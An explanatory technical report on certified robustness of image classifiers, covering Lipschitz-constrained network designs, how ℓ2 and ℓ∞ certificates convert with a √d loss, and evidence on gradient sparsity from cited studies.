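# Why robustness certificates built into a network for one norm are weak under another

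## What does a network that is robust by construction guarantee?

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values and returns a score for each possible class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The length of the list is called the input dimension, written d. For a 32×32 colour image, d is 3,072, because each pixel has three colour values. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which pass the list through a stack of simple layers. Training on labelled examples sets the adjustable numbers inside these layers, called weights.

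An attacker can often change the prediction of networks like these by altering the pixel values so slightly that a person sees no difference. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example and the alteration an adversarial perturbation. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists 2004 attacks on spam filters among the early cases. It credits two groups with independently finding, in 2013, an effective general method that uses the gradient of the network's output to search for a damaging change.

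Many defences withstood the attacks their inventors tried but failed against stronger ones. NIST cites one pair of researchers who bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another team that bypassed thirteen defences. Newer models are also vulnerable. The attack in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) targets only the vision encoder, the part of such a model that processes the image, but it succeeds against several models.

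A certificate is a proven radius around an input within which no attack, including one invented later, can change the predicted class. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), compares how much computation different ways of getting one require. A solver can check an ordinary network exhaustively, but the problem is NP-complete for common designs, so the computation becomes impractical as networks grow. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. A network that is robust by construction has a known limit on its sensitivity built into its layers, and it yields a certificate from a single evaluation.

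### What counts as a small change

Any such guarantee needs a way to measure the size of a change to the input. If δ is the list of changes to the input values, its ℓp norm is (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p). Three cases matter here. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm, the limit as p grows, is the largest absolute change to any single value.

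For an input with three values, the perturbation δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0) has an ℓ1 norm of 0.07, an ℓ2 norm of 0.05 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.04. So a limit of 0.045 allows this perturbation under ℓ∞ but not under ℓ2.

A threat model is the set of perturbations that a guarantee is meant to cover, here usually all those within a stated radius in a stated norm. For an input with two values, the ℓ∞ set is a square, the ℓ2 set of the same radius is a disc inside it, and the ℓ1 set is a diamond inside the disc. An ℓ∞ threat model lets the attacker change every pixel slightly at once. An ℓ1 threat model of the same radius limits the sum of the changes, so the attacker can change one pixel by the full radius or many pixels by much less each. Rotating the picture by a few degrees usually changes it far too much, in any of these norms, for a certificate to cover.

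The robust radius of an input is the distance to the nearest point where the prediction changes. The certified radius is a computable lower bound on the robust radius. The two may differ by a lot, so you cannot tell from a small certified radius alone whether the classifier is fragile or the bound is loose.

Researchers evaluate a whole classifier by its certified accuracy at a fixed radius, which is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and that have a certificate of at least that radius. In *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), the best network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 photographs in ten classes, classifies 92.7% of the test images correctly. Its certified accuracy is 81.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, about 0.14 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 55.8% at 108/255. On 11% of the images, the network is right but its certificate falls short of the smaller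 radius. Attacks within that radius may well fail on some of those images too, but there is no proof that they must. Hu and colleagues state at the outset that their figures concern only ℓ2.

### From sensitivity to a radius

The sensitivity limit behind these certificates is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. A function f has a Lipschitz constant of at most L if

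‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

The Lipschitz constant depends on which norms measure the inputs and outputs. Unless stated otherwise, this report uses the same ℓp norm for both, so "1-Lipschitz in ℓ2" means that the constant is at most 1 when ℓ2 measures both inputs and outputs.

For an ordinary trained network, computing the exact constant is NP-hard. The way around this is to work layer by layer. If one layer changes distances by a factor of at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two together change them by at most L₁ · L₂. The proof takes one line, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, set it out:

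‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · L₁ · ‖x − x′‖.

The middle term appears once as the output of f and once as the input of g, so the same norm has to measure both. A chain of layers that are all 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2 is therefore 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2, however long it is. If the layers' constants are above 1, their product can grow quickly with depth. Thirty layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a bound of roughly 190,000, and dividing by that bound makes the certified radius too small to be useful.

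The step from here to a radius uses the margin, the gap m between the highest and second-highest class scores. Suppose a perturbation changes the prediction from class y to class j. Beforehand y led j by at least m, and afterwards j has caught up. The cheapest way for the scores to meet is halfway, with y falling by m/2 and j rising by m/2. A vector with two entries of size m/2 has ℓp norm 2^(1/p) · m/2, so the output must have moved by at least that much. A network with Lipschitz constant L cannot move its output that far unless the input moves by at least 1/L times as much. Hence the prediction is safe against every perturbation with

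‖δ‖p < (2^(1/p) / 2) · m / L.

For a 1-Lipschitz network, the certified radius is m/√2 in ℓ2 and m/2 in ℓ∞. Luo and colleagues write the general form as m divided by 2^(1−1/p) · L. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses the same argument and adds that no larger radius can be proved from L and m alone, because some function with the same Lipschitz constant and margin loses its prediction at exactly this distance. A particular network may still be robust beyond its certified radius.

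Suppose a network gives a photograph the scores 1.9 for cat, 1.4 for dog and 0.2 for frog, with all other classes lower. The margin is 0.5. If the network is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2, the certified radius is 0.5/√2, about 0.354, so no perturbation of Euclidean length below 0.354 can change the prediction. If the same scores came from a network that is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, the radius would be 0.25, and all 3,072 input values could change at once, each by less than 0.25, without changing the prediction. The two radii describe different sets of perturbations, so the larger radius does not make the ℓ2 guarantee stronger.

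A margin means little without the Lipschitz constant L. Multiplying every score by ten also multiplies the margin and L by ten, so the certified radius doesn't change. Brau and colleagues plot an example around one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 there, but that margin falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

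The derivation does not use the true label. If the photograph in the worked case really shows a dog, the certificate is still valid, and it guarantees that the network will answer "cat" throughout the neighbourhood. As Brau and colleagues stress, a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Certified accuracy takes correctness into account by counting only the inputs that the classifier gets right. This requires labels, so it can be measured on a test set but generally not on the images a deployed system receives.

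### Two families of networks

What remains is to build layers that are 1-Lipschitz in the chosen norm. Two families matter for the comparison between norms.

An ℓ2-Lipschitz network is made of layers constructed so that each has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in ℓ2. For a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, this constant is the largest singular value of W, the greatest factor by which W can stretch a vector's Euclidean length. The designer therefore has to keep that singular value at or below 1. Many designs go further and make W orthogonal, meaning that WᵀW is the identity matrix. A square orthogonal matrix preserves Euclidean length exactly, ‖Wx‖₂ = ‖x‖₂, so a deep stack of such layers does not gradually shrink the differences between inputs. The network needs those differences to produce large margins.

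Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, show how a designer can enforce this. Their layer uses

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and training adjusts V. As long as the columns of V are independent, W comes out orthogonal, whatever values training gives to V. With the single column V = (1, 2), for instance, W sends the vector (5, 0) to (3, −4), and both have length 5. Hu and colleagues get to the same place by another road: their training procedure moves W along the set of orthogonal matrices, with a periodic correction for the small numerical errors that build up. This has let them train networks of one to two billion parameters.

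The linear layers are separated by simple nonlinear operations called activation functions. The most common is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz but discards part of the signal, so many ℓ2-Lipschitz networks instead use MaxMin, which sorts the values in pairs and preserves the vector's length. Standard attention, the central operation in the transformer models behind today's chatbots, has no finite Lipschitz constant in any ℓp norm, so it cannot be used in these networks without modification.

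The guarantee holds only if the network's true Lipschitz constant is no larger than the value L used to compute the radius. Some older methods only penalise weight matrices for deviating from orthogonality, which keeps the constant near 1 but does not guarantee its value. Others estimate the largest singular value by an iteration that approaches it from below, so stopping early gives too small an L and too large a radius. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of one widely used certifier, whose flaws were serious enough that it could certify 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at a radius within which attacks did find adversarial examples. These implementation faults do not invalidate the theorem, but a published radius depends on both the theorem and its implementation.

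An ℓ∞-native network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in the ℓ∞ norm by construction. The ℓ∞-distance net of Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, does away with the weighted sum that ordinary neurons compute. Each neuron (a unit that produces one number of a layer's output) returns

‖x − w‖∞ + b,

the ℓ∞ distance from its input x to a stored vector w, plus a constant b. If no entry of x moves by more than 0.1, this distance cannot change by more than 0.1 either, by the triangle inequality. A small distance signals a good match, so the class scores are the last layer's outputs with the sign reversed.

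Under ℓ∞, bounding each neuron separately is enough to bound the layer, because the layer's ℓ∞ change is the largest change at any of its neurons. But a layer of neurons that each measure an ℓ2 distance is not 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2, as Zhang, Cai and colleagues point out, because many neurons can each change by as much as the input does, and these changes add up in the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ2 designs therefore have to constrain the weight matrix as a whole.

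SortNet, the architecture that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues propose, generalises the distance neuron. Each neuron shifts its inputs by a set of constants, applies a 1-Lipschitz function such as the absolute value, sorts the results from largest to smallest, and takes a weighted sum of the sorted list. The weights must have an ℓ1 norm of at most 1. Suppose they are 0.7, 0.2 and −0.1. If no input changes by more than 0.1, no entry of the sorted list does either, so the sum changes by at most 0.1 × (0.7 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.1. Putting the whole weight on the largest entry, with the absolute value as the function, gives the ℓ∞-distance neuron. Sorting is included because weighted sums under the same limit, each followed by an ordinary activation function, cannot represent some very simple functions.

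In both families, the designer chooses the norm when defining the layers, before any training. An ℓ∞-distance net with random weights is already 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, but it needs training to make accurate predictions with large margins. A typical loss function for an ℓ2-Lipschitz network penalises every training example whose margin is below √2 times the target radius, because the certified radius is the margin divided by √2. Training moves the weights only within the set that the design permits, so the bound holds at every step in the chosen norm, but the design doesn't guarantee an equally good bound in another norm. The matrix W from the example above preserves every Euclidean length, yet it maps (1, −1) to (1.4, −0.2), which increases the ℓ∞ norm from 1 to 1.4.

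## How much does a guarantee in one norm say about another?

A network built for ℓ2 still guarantees something under ℓ∞, because a perturbation that is small in one norm can only be so large in another. For any list x of d numbers, and any p smaller than q,

‖x‖q ≤ ‖x‖p ≤ d^(1/p − 1/q) · ‖x‖q.

If we treat 1/∞ as 0, the factor on the right is √d between ℓ1 and ℓ2 and between ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and d between ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

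To bound the ℓ2 norm in terms of the ℓ∞ norm, let M = ‖x‖∞, the largest absolute value among the d entries of x. The sum of squares includes M², and none of its d terms exceeds M², so it lies between M² and d · M². Taking square roots gives M ≤ ‖x‖₂ ≤ √d · M.

The general case needs slightly more. For the left side, rescale x so that ‖x‖p = 1. Then no entry is larger than 1 in size, and raising such a number to the higher power q cannot increase it. So Σ|xᵢ|^q ≤ Σ|xᵢ|^p = 1, which means that ‖x‖q ≤ 1. The right side follows from Hölder's inequality, which limits a sum of products by a product of two norms. Applied to the list of values |xᵢ|^p and a list of d ones, it gives

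Σ|xᵢ|^p ≤ d^(1 − p/q) · (Σ|xᵢ|^q)^(p/q),

and taking the p-th root of both sides finishes the proof.

Neither inequality can be tightened. If only one entry of x differs from zero, every norm equals the size of that entry, and the left inequality becomes an equality. If all entries have the same size c, then ‖x‖p = d^(1/p) · c, and the right inequality becomes an equality. On a CIFAR-10 image, changing a single value by 0.01 gives a perturbation of size 0.01 in ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1. Changing all 3,072 values by 0.01 gives a perturbation of size 0.01 in ℓ∞, 0.554 in ℓ2 and 30.72 in ℓ1.

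Differences between real images fall between these extremes. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) describes an attempt to rebuild a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat as a weighted average of dog photographs. The remaining error was 0.38 in ℓ∞, 6.65 in ℓ2 and 294.57 in ℓ1. Its ℓ2 norm is about 17 times its ℓ∞ norm, while the inequality allows ratios from 1 to 55.4.

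### Converting a radius

Suppose a network has an ℓ2 certificate of radius r for an input with d coordinates. If an attacker keeps the change to each coordinate below r/√d, the ℓ2 norm of the whole change stays below √d · r/√d = r, so the prediction cannot change. The ℓ2 certificate of radius r therefore gives an ℓ∞ certificate of radius r/√d.

In the other direction, suppose r is an ℓ∞ certificate. Any perturbation with ‖δ‖₂ < r also has ‖δ‖∞ < r, so r is also a valid ℓ2 certificate. In general, for p < q, converting an ℓp certificate to ℓq divides the radius by d^(1/p − 1/q), and converting from ℓq to ℓp leaves it unchanged. The appendix of *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* gives the same rule, but the factor printed there has to be read as a divisor, because multiplying by it would make the radius grow with d.

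These rules are the best available when only the radius is known. The ℓ∞ set of radius r/√d is a cube whose corners lie on the ℓ2 sphere of radius r. Any larger cube has corners outside the sphere, where the certificate does not apply. Proving that a particular classifier is safe there requires more information about it, such as its gradients.

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, but this limit doesn't strengthen guarantees converted between ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Every value can move by up to 0.5 in at least one direction, so for radii of ordinary size the worst perturbation always leads to a valid image. The limit does help when converting to ℓp with p below 1, where the formula for the norm still works but the triangle inequality fails. Levine and Feizi (2022) study this case in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓ_p Threat Models*. Because no value can change by more than 1, an ℓ1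 radius r above 1 becomes an ℓ1/2 radius of r², so a radius of 9 becomes 81. Conversion still did worse than a method designed for ℓ1/2. At an ℓ1/2 radius of 60 on CIFAR-10, the best converted certificates covered 20.8% of test images, while those from the purpose-built method covered 34.4%.

Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l_2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, convert an ℓ1 certificate to ℓ2. They take an ℓ1 radius of 4, which another method had certified on CIFAR-10, and divide it by √d = 32√3, where d = 3072 is the input dimension. This gives an ℓ2 radius of 0.072, about half of 36/255 (0.141), the smallest ℓ2 radius in their own experiments. The paper misprints √d as d, but the result is correct. Under ℓ∞, the same certificate shrinks by the full factor of d, to 4/3072, or about 0.33/255.

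### Why the loss seems to go one way

Converting an ℓ2 certificate of radius r to ℓ∞ reduces the radius to r/√d, a 55-fold reduction on CIFAR-10, while converting an ℓ∞ certificate to ℓ2 leaves the radius unchanged. But converting a certificate to the other norm and back divides its radius by √d whichever norm it starts in, because both round trips include the step from ℓ2 to ℓ∞.

A perturbation spread over the whole image has an ℓ2 norm many times larger than its largest single change, so a useful ℓ2 radius is much larger than a useful ℓ∞ radius. An ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 is large for that norm. It also guarantees an ℓ2 radius of 8/255, but this is less than a quarter of the smallest test radius used by Singla and colleagues, 36/255, and less than a tenth of their largest, 108/255.

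Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, state when two guarantees are truly separate. With p smaller than q, neither set of perturbations contains the other if

d^(1/p − 1/q) · εq > εp > εq,

where εp and εq are the two radii. For an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, this covers every ℓ2 radius between 2/255 and 110.9/255, and so all the radii that Singla and colleagues test. Croce and Hein also compared actual attacks, using ℓ1 and ℓ∞ sets with radii in the corresponding range. On normally trained networks, none of the adversarial examples found within the ℓ1 set lay inside the ℓ∞ set, and none of those found within the ℓ∞ set lay inside the ℓ1 set. The overlap between the two threat models was of no use to a defender there.

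*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) uses the usual ℓ2 radius, 36/255, with the intention that the ℓ2 ball have about the same volume as the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255. But the approximation it uses, ε₂ = √(d/π) · ε∞, gives 36/255 only if d is 1,024, the number of pixels. With all 3,072 colour values, the radius would be about 62.5/255.

Comparing volumes doesn't show how much of one ball another covers, because two sets of equal volume can have almost nothing in common. *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices* (2021) proves that the fraction shared by ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls of equal volume tends to zero as the dimension d grows. For CIFAR-10, where d = 3072, it is already below a trillionth. A short calculation helps explain this. If each coordinate's change is drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, its square averages ε²/3, so the ℓ2 norm of the whole perturbation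 is close to √(3072/3) · ε = 32ε. For ε = 2/255, that is 64/255. A typical random point of the ℓ∞ ball therefore lies outside an ℓ2 ball of radius 36/255, and the corners, at 110.9/255, are much further out.

### Benchmark radii at four image sizes

The table applies the rules to radii that researchers commonly report. The ℓ∞ radii for MNIST (28×28 grey images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 come from *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021). The ℓ2 radii for 224×224 images, the usual input size for ImageNet photographs, are the ends of the range in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020). The row for 64×64 images reuses the CIFAR-10 radii, and the last row reuses the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ radii as targets. The fourth column converts an ℓ2 certificate to ℓ∞, and the fifth gives the ℓ2 certificate needed to reach an ℓ∞ target by conversion. In every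 row, an ℓ∞ certificate keeps the same radius when converted to ℓ2.

| Input | d | √d | ℓ2 certificate → ℓ∞ certificate | ℓ∞ target → ℓ2 certificate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28×28 grey | 784 | 28 | 1.58 → 0.056 | 0.1 → 2.8; 0.3 → 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 colour | 3,072 | 55.4 | 36/255 → 0.65/255; 108/255 → 1.95/255 | 2/255 → 0.435; 8/255 → 1.74 |
| 64×64 colour | 12,288 | 110.9 | 36/255 → 0.32/255; 108/255 → 0.97/255 | 2/255 → 0.87; 8/255 → 3.48 |
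| 224×224 colour | 150,528 | 388 | 0.5 → 0.33/255; 3.5 → 2.3/255 | 2/255 → 3.04; 8/255 → 12.2 |

Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest possible change is 1/255. The converted radius of 0.65/255 on CIFAR-10 is smaller than that, so against an attacker who has to submit an ordinary image file, the certificate covers only the original file. An attacker who can feed unrounded numbers straight into the network can make smaller changes, and the certificate still protects against those within the radius. Even 108/255, the largest of the three usual ℓ2 radii, converts to slightly less than 2/255.

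The MNIST row shows a different difficulty. According to *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, no two digits in the set are closer than 3.24 in ℓ2. Suppose two images with different labels are about that far apart, and a classifier gets both right. Their safe ℓ2 balls cannot overlap, so the two radii add up to at most about 3.24. Reaching an ℓ∞ target of 0.1 by conversion requires an ℓ2 radius of 2.8, so at most one of the images can reach it that way, however good the ℓ2 training. Both could still be certified directly in ℓ∞ at 0.1, provided that some pixel differs between them by at least 0.2.

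### What resolution does to an ℓ2 radius

Doubling the height and width of an image multiplies d by four and √d by two, so a fixed ℓ2 radius covers a uniform change half as large. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 covers a change of 0.65/255 in every value at 32×32, 0.32/255 at 64×64 and 0.09/255 at 224×224.

An attacker who changes n values by 1/255 each makes a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of √n/255. An ℓ2 certificate of 36/255 therefore covers up to 1,295 such changes, wherever in the image they fall. That is 42% of the values in a CIFAR-10 image and less than 1% of those in a 224×224 image. To cover a change of 1/255 to every value at 224×224, a network would need a certified ℓ2 radius of about 388/255, or 1.52.

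This is partly an effect of how ℓ2 distance scales with resolution. Copying each pixel of two images into a 2×2 block doubles the ℓ2 distance between them, although they look no more different than before. Their ℓ∞ distance stays the same. An ℓ2 radius meant to cover the same visible change should therefore grow with √d, so 36/255 at 32×32 corresponds to 252/255 at 224×224. If certified ℓ2 radii grew at that rate, the ℓ∞ radii they imply would not shrink as resolution increased.

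Reported ℓ2 radii have grown more slowly than √d. In *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, the largest reported ℓ2 radius is 2.25 on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on ImageNet, an increase of just over half, while √d rises sevenfold. Converted to ℓ∞, they are about 10.4/255 and 2.3/255. Reported ranges are only a rough guide, since researchers choose the largest radius to report, and few test images on either dataset have certificates that large.

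Converted certificates also do poorly in direct comparisons with purpose-built ones. In the experiments in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, the randomized-smoothing methods that certify in another norm and then convert to ℓ2 were uncompetitive on CIFAR-10 and Malimg, the two datasets with the most input values. Malimg is a set of malware programs rendered as 512×512 grey images, so its √d is 512.

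## Why does an ℓ2-Lipschitz network lose a factor of √d under ℓ∞?

The conversion rule divides an ℓ2 radius by √d because it uses only that radius and no other information about the classifier. Whether a particular network is actually that much weaker under ℓ∞ depends on its gradient, which lists how fast a score changes with each of the d input values.

Let f be the gap between the score of the predicted class and the score of one rival class, and let g be the gradient of f at the input x. For a small perturbation δ,

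f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d.

An attacker wants to make the gap as small as possible. If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker does best by moving every value by the full ε, against the sign of its slope. Each term then contributes −ε|gᵢ|, so the gap falls by ε‖g‖₁. If the limit is on the Euclidean length of δ instead, the attacker does best by moving straight against g, and the gap falls by ε‖g‖₂. In each case, g is measured in the dual of the norm that limits δ. ℓ1 is the dual of ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, derives the general rule and identifies the ℓ∞ case with the fast gradient sign method, a standard one-step attack.

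For larger perturbations the slopes may change along the way. The gap can still fall by no more than ε times the largest ‖g‖₁ on the straight line from x to x + δ. A guarantee under ℓ∞ therefore needs a limit on the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, whereas an ℓ2-Lipschitz network limits only the ℓ2 norm. The norm inequality, applied this time to the gradient, gives

‖g‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖g‖₂,

with equality when all the slopes have the same size.

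The margin constant carries over. If a network is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2, the difference between two of its scores can change by up to √2 times the size of the input change, so ‖g‖₂ is at most √2 and ‖g‖₁ is at most √(2d). A margin of m therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of

m / √(2d).

On CIFAR-10, √(2d) is about 78.4. The cat photograph, with a margin of 0.5 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.354, gets an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0064, or 1.6/255. Reaching 8/255 this way would require a margin of 2.46.

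The √d factor does not grow with depth. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) bounds a single layer's Lipschitz constant, with inputs measured in ℓ∞ and outputs in ℓ2, by √d times the layer's largest singular value. Only the first layer needs this mixed bound, because every later layer can be measured in ℓ2. Measuring every layer in ℓ∞ would give a far worse bound. The ℓ∞ constant of a matrix is the largest ℓ1 norm of any of its rows, which can be as large as √n for an n×n orthogonal matrix, and these factors would multiply from layer to layer.

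### Two linear classifiers

Suppose a two-class classifier predicts from the sign of f(x) = w·x + b, where the weight vector w has an ℓ2 norm of 1. The gradient is w everywhere, so the calculation above is exact. The distance from x to the decision boundary is |f(x)| in ℓ2 and |f(x)|/‖w‖₁ in ℓ∞. The factor of √2 does not appear because the classifier has only one score. If f(x) = 0.5 and d = 3,072, the ℓ2 radius is 0.5 and the converted ℓ∞ radius is 0.5/√d = 0.5/55.4, or about 2.3/255, regardless of w.

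Now let every weight equal 1/√d. The ℓ1 norm of w is d · 1/√d = √d, so the true ℓ∞ distance is also 2.3/255. An attacker who lowers every value by slightly more than that changes the prediction. The converted certificate is therefore exact, and the full factor of √d is a loss in actual robustness.

If one weight is instead 1 and the rest are 0, the ℓ1 norm is 1, and the attacker has to change that one input value by 0.5, or 127.5/255. The converted certificate is still 2.3/255, which is 55 times too small. With k equal weights of 1/√k and the rest zero, the ℓ1 norm is √k, so the real loss depends on how many input values the classifier uses.

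### Why orthogonal layers do not make gradients sparse

A rotation of the input space turns one of these weight vectors into the other. Rotations preserve Euclidean length, so if f(x) is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2, then f(Qx) is too, for every orthogonal matrix Q. The ℓ2 constraint therefore allows both the one-pixel and all-pixel classifiers. But the rotation changes the ℓ1 norm of the weights, which is why the two classifiers differ so much under ℓ∞.

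The same holds inside a deep network. Backpropagation computes the gradient at the input by starting from the scores and multiplying by the transpose of each layer's matrix in turn. If the matrix is square and orthogonal, this step preserves the gradient's ℓ2 norm, and a MaxMin activation only reorders the entries. Neither step favours a gradient with a few large entries over one with many small entries. A random orthogonal matrix would spread a vector with a single non-zero entry across nearly all coordinates.

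Trockman and Kolter (2021) built orthogonal convolutional layers in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*. On random inputs, layers that did not reduce the number of channels changed Euclidean length by less than one part in 100,000. Preserving length does not reduce the network's slope under ℓ∞, which is the ℓ1 norm of its gradient, because among equally spread-out gradients, one with a larger ℓ2 norm also has a larger ℓ1 norm.

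A square orthogonal first layer preserves the Euclidean length of an ℓ∞ perturbation. If each of the d input values changes by ε, the perturbation has Euclidean length ε√d, and so does the change in the layer's output. How much this changes the scores depends on the later layers.

The ℓ2 constraint does not make the gradient less spread out, but other parts of the design might. Convolutional filters treat neighbouring pixels differently from distant ones, and so do patterns learned from real images.

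### How dense are the gradients of trained networks?

The ratio ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂, which lies between 1 and √d, measures how evenly a gradient is spread. In a gradient of pure noise, the entries are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The average absolute value of an entry is then √(2/π) · σ, about 0.8σ, so ‖g‖₁ is close to 0.8σd, while ‖g‖₂ is close to σ√d. The ratio is therefore about 80% of its worst-case value √d, or about 44 on CIFAR-10.

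Only extreme sparsity changes this by much, because the ratio falls with the square root of the number of non-zero entries. If 10% of the entries are non-zero and equal in size, the ratio is still 17.5.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, measured the spread of real gradients. They used Hoyer sparsity,

(√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) / (√d − 1),

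which is 0 when all entries have the same size and 1 when only one is non-zero. They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 4,096 neurons to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. Ordinary training gave a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.12. Adversarial training, which trains on images that an ℓ∞ attack has altered, gave 0.20. A related method that penalises how far the score can move within the ℓ∞ ball gave 0.22. Solving the formula for the ratio gives the values in the table. The last column is √d divided by the ratio, the factor by which the inequality ‖g‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖g‖₂ overstates the ℓ1 norm.

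| Gradient, d = 3,072 | ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ | Share of √d | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One non-zero entry | 1 | 2% | 55 |
| 1% of entries, equal size | 5.6 | 10% | 10 |
| 10% of entries, equal size | 17.5 | 32% | 3.2 |
| Lunk and colleagues, ℓ∞ penalty | 43.5 | 78% | 1.28 |
| Independent Gaussian entries | 44.2 | 80% | 1.25 |
| Lunk and colleagues, ℓ∞ adversarial training | 44.5 | 80% | 1.24 |
| Lunk and colleagues, ordinary training | 48.9 | 88% | 1.13 |
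| All entries equal size | 55.4 | 100% | 1 |

The ordinary networks had gradients that were less sparse than Gaussian noise, and the methods that made them sparser only made them about as sparse as the noise. A rise in Hoyer sparsity from 0.12 to 0.20 lowers the ratio of the gradient's ℓ1 norm to its ℓ2 norm by 9%.

Lunk and colleagues explain the direction of the change with the dual norm. Training against ℓ∞ attacks acts roughly like a penalty on the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient, and ℓ1 penalties favour sparse solutions. Training against ℓ2 attacks penalises the ℓ2 norm instead, which does not favour sparsity. They proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer, in the limit of many neurons, much data and small attacks. Experiments on a deeper network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, gave consistent results. ℓ∞ training raised Hoyer sparsity, while ℓ2 training left it about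 the same or slightly lowered it. In a two-dimensional example where the data left part of the decision boundary undetermined, that part ran parallel to the axes after ℓ∞ training and roughly along a diagonal after ℓ2 training. A diagonal boundary is the worst case for ℓ∞ in two dimensions, because both components of the gradient have the same size.

None of these networks is ℓ2-Lipschitz by construction, so the figures are only indirect evidence about networks that are. But even ℓ∞ training produces very little sparsity, so it seems doubtful that sparse gradients would arise on their own under an ℓ2 constraint.

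Networks that resist ℓ∞ attacks seem to do so mainly by having smaller gradients overall. According to *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), the gradient of the loss (the error measure that training minimises) has an ℓ1 norm about a hundred times smaller in robust models than in ordinary models of the same architecture. Sparsity lowered the ratio by only about a tenth in the frog-and-ship networks, so it probably accounts for little of this hundredfold drop.

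Dense gradients also explain why tests with random noise can mislead. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in SNNs with Sparse Gradients* (2024), which studies networks that communicate in discrete spikes, compares the worst ℓ∞ perturbation with one whose entries are drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. To first order, the attack's squared effect on the score is 3(‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)² times that of the noise. At the Gaussian ratio of 44, the attack moves the score about 77 times as far as typical noise with the same limit per pixel.

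### Does the weakness grow with image size?

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) argue in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that ordinary networks become more vulnerable as √d grows because of how their weights are initialised. Their basic case is one neuron connected to all d inputs. Standard initialisation draws the weights at random with variance proportional to 1/d, which keeps the neuron's output at a sensible size however many inputs it has. Each weight then has a typical size of 1/√d. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε can shift every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which moves the output by about ε · d · 1/√d = ε√d.

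They proved the same scaling for deep ReLU networks, whether fully connected or convolutional. At initialisation, the ℓ2 norm of a score's gradient does not depend on d, and its ℓ1 norm grows as √d. An ℓ2-Lipschitz design puts a hard limit on this ℓ2 norm, which initialisation keeps steady on average. If the design's gradients are as spread out across the input coordinates as those at initialisation, their ℓ1 norm also grows as √d.

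The theorems assume that the weights are random and independent, which is no longer true after training, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Accuracy on clean images stayed the same, but the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient grew in proportion to √d, and the share of predictions that an ℓ∞ attack could change also rose.

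This growth is not inevitable. In the experiment, each pixel becomes a 2×2 block of copies, so a network could average each block and then apply the original classifier. Each slope would split into four slopes a quarter as large, leaving the ℓ1 norm unchanged and halving the ℓ2 norm. An ℓ2-Lipschitz network could then double all its scores and stay within its Lipschitz bound. This would double the ℓ1 norm, but rescaling the scores doesn't change the true ℓ∞ radius, so copying pixels need not make a classifier more fragile.

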